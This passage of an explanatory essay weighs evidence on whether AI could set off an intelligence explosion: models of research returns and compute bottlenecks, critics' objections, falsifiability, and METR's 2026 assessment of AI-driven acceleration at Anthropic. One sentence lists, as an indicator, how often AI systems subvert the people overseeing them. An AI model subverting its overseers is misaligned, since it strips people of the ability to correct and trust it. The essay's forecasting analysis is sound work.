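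Growth faster than exponential is much easier to get than a singularity. Suppose each trip around the loop takes a year and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 2, the yearly values are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The percentage growth rises every year, but the value is always finite. In the smooth equations that most modellers use, growth like this would have to end in a singularity. Ord finds that when the loop takes time, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case.

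Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some parts of AI development, such as replacing the current method of printing chips, take decades. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its own work in seconds, but it would soon run out of such improvements if the model itself stayed the same. He therefore sketches an explosion in phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace that humans set. As AI takes over, generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once generation time can fall no further, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit.

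This corrects the mathematics but does not make anyone much safer. As Ord says, if AI ran research at ten times the human pace, even with no change in the shape of the curve, people would face a decade of progress every year.

### Estimates of the returns

Whether growth accelerates still depends on *r*. Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to estimate *r* in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research group Epoch AI. They used counts of academic papers as a rough measure of research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language modelling, and compared this with estimates of how quickly software in each field had become more efficient. If effort doubles and efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2.

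Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is very large. The 90% range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which are consistent with either an intelligence explosion or progress that slows down.

Chan and colleagues calculated what the central estimates would imply if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared. Across the fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

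If the same series of doublings continues, efficiency becomes infinite after about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up arrives only about two months before the model stops making sense. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because Jones's duplication term should be at most 1. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which seems unlikely in a large organisation. With λ set to 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump from replacing thousands of researchers with millions.

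A bigger problem is that paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another, as when researchers brought residual connections, a standard component, into language models from computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software for language models became about three times as efficient each year. Comparing these growth rates on a logarithmic scale, with computing given two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

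That figure depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list published estimates for leading models that range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold a year for the whole process. With these estimates, the same calculation gives values of *r* from 0.8 to 2.0.

Estimates of *r* also have biases that nobody knows how to remove. Software and computing power improved together, and some algorithms help only when models are large, so researchers may credit software with gains that required more computers. That would make their estimates too high for a world in which the supply of computers is fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software produced half of recent progress. But most estimates leave out improvements made after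 pretraining, which may make them too low.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the number of AI researchers, or something similar. Ord points out that an equation about efficiency describes an explosion of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. They also note that Jones's equation has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it would let infinitely many brilliant researchers complete all AI research in five minutes without waiting for any experiments.

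### Experiments need computers

A million AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas to find out which ones work. If they had to share the same computers as before, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, enough extra thought can make up for a shortage of computers, perhaps because researchers design better experiments or choose more promising ones. When σ is below 1, the supply of computers limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are.

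Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ changes the conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, λ must still be greater than β. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning ideas would get easier to find as software improved. But then a fixed team of humans could have produced an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

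Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies responded by using far more computing per employee. This suggests that computing can replace people, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58. But leading models also grew enormously, so testing ideas near the frontier required bigger experiments each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

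The 27 observations, one for each company in each year, either permit an explosion or practically rule it out, depending on what you count. Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption meant that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

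In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but less than they would with more computers. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so extra AI labour would have only a third of the effect. This cuts all their estimates of *r* to a third, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think bottlenecks are less likely to prevent rapid self-improvement. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they argue that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers could keep speeding up both. This argument assumes that useful experiments stay the same size. If experiments have to grow with the frontier model, a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for both by the same proportion.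 The company can then train a larger model, but it can't run more near-frontier experiments than before.

Progress could still become dangerously fast despite a bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives an example using a standard formula with σ at about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30 times, but at that speed a year of progress would take 12 days. If the formula gives thought and computing equal weight, the limit falls to four times when σ is 0.67 and to twice when σ is 0.5. Knowing only that σ is below 1 therefore does not show how fast progress could become, and the data cannot distinguish a σ of 0.8 from one of 0.5.

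### Tasks that only people can do

AI may also fail to automate some part of the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the other 10%, the research would take a tenth of the time. Improving the AI's 90% further would not make the research any faster.

The ceiling on speed rises as people's share of the work shrinks. It is 20 times the old speed when people do 5% of the work, and 100 times when they do 1%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better AI does more research with each computer and also reduces the share of tasks that need a human. If that share falls quickly enough, the ceiling keeps rising before research reaches it. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it covers only the limit set by human work.

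In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model what happens when AI also speeds up other technologies and the rest of the economy. Chan and colleagues say the model shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate.

Such models treat the economy as a network of feedback loops. Better AI produces better software, but it also earns money that buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. The modellers put the strengths of all these connections into a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself. If it is above 1, progress accelerates. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, this amounts to adding up three contributions. If the software loop contributes 0.6, money spent on chips and data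 for training contributes 0.3, and money spent on chips for research contributes 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though none of the three would be enough alone.

Even if improvements from software alone would slow down and stop, AI could still speed up its own improvement through feedback loops in the wider economy. These loops are slower, so people would probably have years of warning while companies built factories and power stations. Researchers have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate, so nobody can say how fast the share of work done by humans will fall.

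### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for an intelligence explosion driven by software.

The test is whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is *r*, the second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient. If *r* is 1.5 but the other numbers are 0.8 and 0.5, the product is only 0.6, so an explosion has not necessarily started when *r* is above 1. The value of *r* indicates what to expect once AI can do all the research.

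To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. By this estimate, the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but they think it has recently been getting stronger.

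The 15% is too rough to treat as an exact threshold. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if AI passed the real threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient would reduce the total computing power needed to 55% of what it was. Making it infinitely efficient would reduce the total to 50%, and then progress would stop until someone improved the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such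 as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

AI might also become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. The company that owned it would see its algorithms become more efficient very quickly, but little would change in hospitals and factories. Such an AI would still be dangerous if its skills included breaking into computers, but that danger would be different from the one Good had in mind.

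### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that AI would improve as quickly as a singularity requires. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that such rapid improvement would follow.

His criticism of the older arguments is convincing. Chalmers needed to show that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average human. This is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Bostrom modeled the rate of AI improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving AI. To predict an intelligence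 explosion, he assumed that the difficulty falls as AI improves. He supported this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and treated the effort behind it as constant, but the effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Thorstad then gives five reasons to doubt that a singularity will happen. He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

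Ord replies that a curve can fit well over a long range before it fails, and that a model of explosive growth needs to be right only over that range. The claim Thorstad disputes is also unusually strong, since it requires growth to continue until machines surpass people by about as much as people surpass mice. Chan and colleagues' claim requires only that years of progress happen in months, which takes less evidence to establish. They haven't established it either, and they call their evidence preliminary.

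Good ideas also become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them, so AI will face this too. He is right, but Jones's equation already includes this effect as β, and an explosion requires only that λ be larger than β.

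Thorstad's main example leaves considerable room for an intelligence explosion. Moore's law held for 43 years at one doubling every two years, or about 21 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of about 5, though it would be lower for thought alone, because the effort figure includes spending on equipment as well as labour. Chips kept improving exponentially even as research on them became 18 times less productive, because people kept adding effort. In an intelligence explosion, AI would add that effort itself. Thorstad could fairly reply that β may rise as the best ideas run out, which past averages can't rule out.

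Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks has fared better. He argues that one obstacle is enough to hold up the whole process, and he doubts that AI could make mining, construction and power generation thousands of times faster overnight. Those obstacles would not stop a software explosion, which uses chips that companies already own. He also suspected that algorithms might already be close to the best possible. That now looks wrong, at least for the years since he wrote. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 broadly supports Thorstad's general point about bottlenecks.

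Thorstad's objection about physical limits is harder to dispute. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push much more power through them. Everyone in the debate agrees that growth must end somewhere. Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually fall below 1, and Ord lists half a dozen possible ceilings, from the training data available to the energy of a single star. Nobody knows whether the nearest ceiling is just above human ability or far beyond it, and none of the models can settle this, because Jones's equation contains no ceiling. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the start of an explosion, but it leaves the size of one unknown.

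Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. In 2013, Yudkowsky had called this possibility an ["intelligence fizzle"]. He thought human evolution was evidence against it, since our ancestors did not need exponentially more time for each substantial gain in brainpower, although he called his own version of this argument incredibly oversimplified.

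Ord replies that whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. For intelligence in general, nobody knows which measure is the natural one. This makes Thorstad's examples much weaker, but it also means that his opponents can't treat an exponential curve as a measure of growing intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues more usefully ask how much faster research goes when AI improves by a given amount, which people can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is.

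### Findings that could change a decision

It makes almost no difference to a government whether AI progress will have a true mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite, because a 16-fold increase every year would overwhelm its plans just as much.

It is also unclear whether companies need large experiments to improve AI. If they do, a government could slow an intelligence explosion by limiting the computing power they use for research. If AI can replace most of those experiments with careful thought, the limit would achieve little, and the government would need another way to slow the explosion. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and measuring how much less those with smaller amounts discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies can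 afford the largest runs, so outsiders could not settle the question alone.

Generation time could matter just as much, because people might be able to limit how short it gets. In Solomonoff's model with a minimum generation time of three months, speed eventually grows 16-fold a year. If the law required six months between generations, it would grow fourfold a year. Ord proposes that governments consider making leading companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training that rewards correct answers. A steady fall in these times would be a reason to act, though no measurement over a limited period can show how the process will end.

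A better version of the comparison between 9% and 15% could serve as the kind of trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree on in advance. To improve it, economists need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They have rough estimates for people and experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the cost of running the AI systems, which is the part that would grow in an intelligence explosion.

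## Can the singularity hypothesis be tested?

The prediction of a singularity cannot be proven false if it has no date. Yudkowsky's 1996 extrapolation pointed to 2021, and when that year passed, people still expected a singularity later in the century. When critics point out that AI has improved enormously without runaway self-improvement, believers can reply that it has not yet reached the level at which this would begin. Nobody knows what that level is, so believers can give the same reply at any future date. Critics conclude that the hypothesis has no predictive value because it is compatible with every possible future.

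### Sixty quiet years

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes this objection more forcefully than most. He counts "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper. Systems built to improve themselves gained for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and humans came up with every major new design between 2023 and 2025. To the reply that AI has not yet reached the necessary level, El Louadi answers that its performance has improved smoothly with computing power over a more than millionfold range, with no bend where self-improvement might have begun.

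His main graph can't support that last point. He calculated its curve from the growth of computing power, using a published formula that links computing power to performance. The calculation leaves out better algorithms, so the curve would have stayed smooth even if AI had begun to invent them. A second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%.

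El Louadi argues more convincingly that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on what they expected. Suppose someone in 1965 gave a 50% chance to an explosion within a hundred years and thought every year equally likely. Sixty years without one would eliminate 30 of those 50 percentage points by 2025. The remaining 20 points, set against the 50 for no explosion, would reduce the estimate to 20/70, or about 29%. Someone who expected an explosion only once AI could do most AI research would have learned almost nothing from the same sixty years, because no AI could do it. This position is reasonable, but anyone who holds it should say how people will recognise that the condition has been met.

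### A matter of faith?

Some critics have compared belief in the singularity to religion. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, distinguish three views about when people may believe in something momentous that they can't see. Rationalists require a proof or a strong argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord conclude that the arguments for a singularity within about a century fail and that nobody can perceive one, so believers must be fideists. They think fideism might be acceptable in religion, but not in science or engineering.

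This scheme leaves little room for ordinary forecasting. Nobody can now prove or observe what the world's population will be in 2060, but demographers can estimate it from birth rates without relying on religious faith. Vinge replied similarly that pure rationalism was not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for an uncertain future should write several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

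Bringsjord and Bringsjord offered one observation against the singularity, which was that a sharp toddler used ordinary language far better than any computer. That was fair in 2011. Language models now write legal briefs, so the observation no longer counts against the singularity, and by the same reasoning its reversal should count a little in favour. The singularity hypothesis is therefore at least partly open to evidence, since computers' progress with language affects how much support it has.

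Scholars of religion have made a subtler comparison. Geraci and Robinson, in the journal *Zygon*, recall Geraci's argument that the popular claims of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The resemblance may help explain why the idea attracts people, and it is a good reason to check one's motives, but it doesn't show whether AI can speed up AI research. It is also much closer for Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines than for Good's loop, which includes no promise of salvation.

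### Claims that can fail

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, which means that some possible observation would contradict it. Finding a black swan would disprove "All swans are white" and prove "There is a black swan somewhere," but failing to find one would not disprove the second claim, because there is always another lake to search.

The claim that AI will someday cause an intelligence explosion has no deadline, so an explosion would confirm it but no number of years without one could refute it. Those years also couldn't confirm the sceptics' claim that AI will never cause an explosion, although an explosion would refute it. Most of the claims that researchers now argue about are narrower, and evidence could show them to be false.

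| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion will happen someday | Nothing anyone could observe |
| Once AI does all AI research, progress will speed up (*r* is above 1) | Progress slows after AI takes over, while computing power stays the same |
| AI had doubled one company's pace of progress by October 2026 | The company's records show a smaller increase, or another cause |
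| AI will outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027 | 2028 begins without such an AI |

The unfalsifiability objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a singularity will happen "someday", but not against narrower claims. However, people can retreat from a narrow claim to a vague one when the evidence goes against them, or say their prediction was confirmed when the evidence shows something much weaker.

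Several people announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Altman placed himself "in the singularity" in July, and Clark told economists much the same in October. In May, Clark had put a 60% chance on recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. Because that forecast gives a probability and a date, it can count against him, provided that someone defines the event. If recursive self-improvement includes any help from AI in building the next AI, it had already happened when he wrote.

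Whether the singularity has begun depends on how it is defined. If it is Vinge's horizon, beyond which people cannot predict, it has not begun. Anthropic still forecasts how its future models will score, and METR's researchers were able to study such a forecast, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If it is Good's explosion, progress would have to be many times as fast as before, and the best measurement so far is about twice as fast. If it is the steep part of Kurzweil's curve, someone could have announced it in 1950 with as much justification, because an exponential curve looks steep when you look back from any point on it. Announcements that the singularity has begun are thus either false or too vague to test, but the company records behind them are more useful.

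### What companies measure

Anthropic has published the most data. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware listed other figures from the company. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a test of making training code run faster, the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures. The speed test also suits an AI unusually well, because it can time its own code and try again.

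Researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and argue about the results, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), of METR, tried several standard economic models, and the gain per researcher was above a factor of two in all of them. He assumed that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and no wordier. This is a big assumption about code written by AI, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

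A more direct measure is how much AI research people have handed over to AI. According to Anthropic, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. This is a fast rise, but even if AI did its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining 74% may also include the hardest parts.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a broader set of indicators than benchmark scores, which may not reflect what happens inside a company. These include how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital such as computers, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Companies could fake these indicators less easily than a benchmark score, since payrolls and computing bills exist for other reasons, but outsiders rarely see the data.

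Asking staff is easier but much less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and judged it weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give accurate estimates in such surveys. By October, Anthropic's employees were answering informal polls with emoji, and some reported that the latest model made them 12 times as fast.

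Anthropic had at least defined a dramatic acceleration in advance, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the test. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect that it will be. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. A claim like this can be shown to be false, so it largely meets Popper's standard of falsifiability.

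The test proved hard to apply. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Describing that figure as "less than two" is accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

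### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR could make this calculation because Anthropic let METR researchers work at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

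METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the latter difference: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. These estimates apply to well-specified tasks, where a computer or an expert can tell whether an answer is right.

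METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. El Louadi's observation that people supply the major ideas had held up fairly well a year later, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

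METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, especially for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, but it leaves the public with a scientific claim that only METR and Anthropic can test. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, the removed material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up.

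Much therefore depends on whether people trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Companies do give it access and free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. These disclosures are to its credit, but they don't replace the data.

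Public data wouldn't have been enough to detect the change. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. Outsiders testing for an intelligence explosion have only older models to study, and the company decides how far those lag behind its newest ones.

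### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Cotra explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require researchers to get much more than twice as much done. In Cotra's example, better software and more training compute each used to supply half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need experiments to find those improvements. If thought and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computers for experiments grows only as fast as before, tripling the pace of software improvement takes about nine times as much thought.

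Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. It would be as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each calendar day. She notes that her guess is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain in the emoji polls.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not compute for experiments. Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, because if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test and it makes sense to give them more compute.

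Tadepalli's argument uses a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the computing power for experiments, beyond its usual growth, speeds up software progress by a factor of 2^0.45, about 1.37. After adding the unchanged contribution of training compute, he calculates that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

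Tadepalli also tests whether anyone believes the large estimates of AI's help. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than lose its best AI models. By a related calculation, it would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose those models. He suspects that the researchers would disagree. OpenAI put a similar question to its staff, and the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the latest models. Those answers imply that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast.

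Asking people what they would sacrifice is better than an emoji poll, because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to give away a third of their computers. But OpenAI asked about its latest models compared with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable assistant, so the answer excludes GPT-5.2's own contribution. For that reason, and because OpenAI is a different company, the true figure for Anthropic could be well above 1.3 and still far below 10.

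Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), published on 28 November, puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% once the extra experiments are counted. Some of this dispute is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, one person can credit the computers and another the AI. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. A company can increase its computing power unusually fast for a year or two, but the resulting acceleration fades when it runs short of chips or money. Acceleration from better AI could be self-reinforcing. Tadepalli also concludes that limits on computing power for research would be more effective than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

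Tadepalli, like many others, had written off Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, on the assumption that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models did extremely well on benchmarks. If help from AI now decided which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody outside the company knows how good DeepMind's internal models are.

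Tadepalli's remaining objection would apply even if METR were right about everything. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but superintelligence requires AI that outdoes people at nearly everything else too. Many sceptics expect the obstacle to come after AI research has been automated, when AI needs data from hospitals, courtrooms and factories that it can't produce by thinking. METR's findings give these sceptics no reason to change their minds, but they do challenge people who thought it would be years before AI noticeably sped up AI research.

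### What would count against an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep getting faster, but METR measured only one increase, to 1.9 times the old pace. At that pace, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months. The pace might stay there, fall back or keep rising, and a twelve-month average is not enough to tell which.

Later measurements could test the hypothesis. If the share of Anthropic's work that AI does under light supervision rises from 26% to 80% but progress stays at twice the old pace, the feedback loop would be much weaker than people who expect an explosion believe. A return to the old pace would be stronger evidence against their view. According to Cotra, AI has to help more and more just to sustain a doubled pace, because easy ideas run out sooner. If AI kept improving and progress slowed anyway, the past year would look like a temporary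 acceleration. And if AI became excellent at AI research but hardly improved at running a business or treating patients, that would be evidence against the climb to superintelligence, regardless of what happened inside the laboratories.

These tests work only if people commit to them in advance. Redwood Research did so in the title of its post on Mythos, in which the author promises that he "would radically shorten" his timelines if the claimed fourfold gain were real. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report that the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied. The model was too cautious, but it could be proved wrong, unlike a prediction that the singularity will happen "someday". Tadepalli complains that people's reactions to such news are "suspiciously asymmetric".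 Someone who shortens their timelines by years on good evidence for an explosion should also lengthen them on good evidence against one.

Sceptics who wait for proof of the singularity hypothesis face a risk that sceptics of most other hypotheses don't. In Solomonoff's model, the first sign of acceleration comes when the second doubling takes less time than the first, one year before the model reaches infinity. Waiting for the third doubling to make sure leaves six months, and each further confirmation halves the remaining time. Real progress would hit limits that the model ignores, but observers would still get the best evidence for an explosion while it was happening.

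These measures may also fail when they matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and models increasingly get near-perfect scores on the benchmarks behind AECI. A government that wants time to respond will have to act on weaker evidence than a scientist would like, and accept some false alarms.

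Even when a company sets a threshold in advance, its models can cross it before anyone is sure they have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. By the time METR published this finding on 5 November, Anthropic had made further progress that would have taken about seven months at the old rate, if METR's estimate of the pace is right.

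## How accurate have forecasts of a singularity been?

People have been predicting dates for a singularity for about sixty years, and some of those dates have passed. In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* gives his date for the singularity itself as around 2045.

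| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Failed |
| Moravec (1988) | A supercomputer with the computing power of a human brain by 2010 | Came true early, by his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | Singularity by 2021 | Failed, after he had withdrawn it |
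| Kurzweil (2005) | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open, and may depend on the rules |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Singularity around 2045 | Open |

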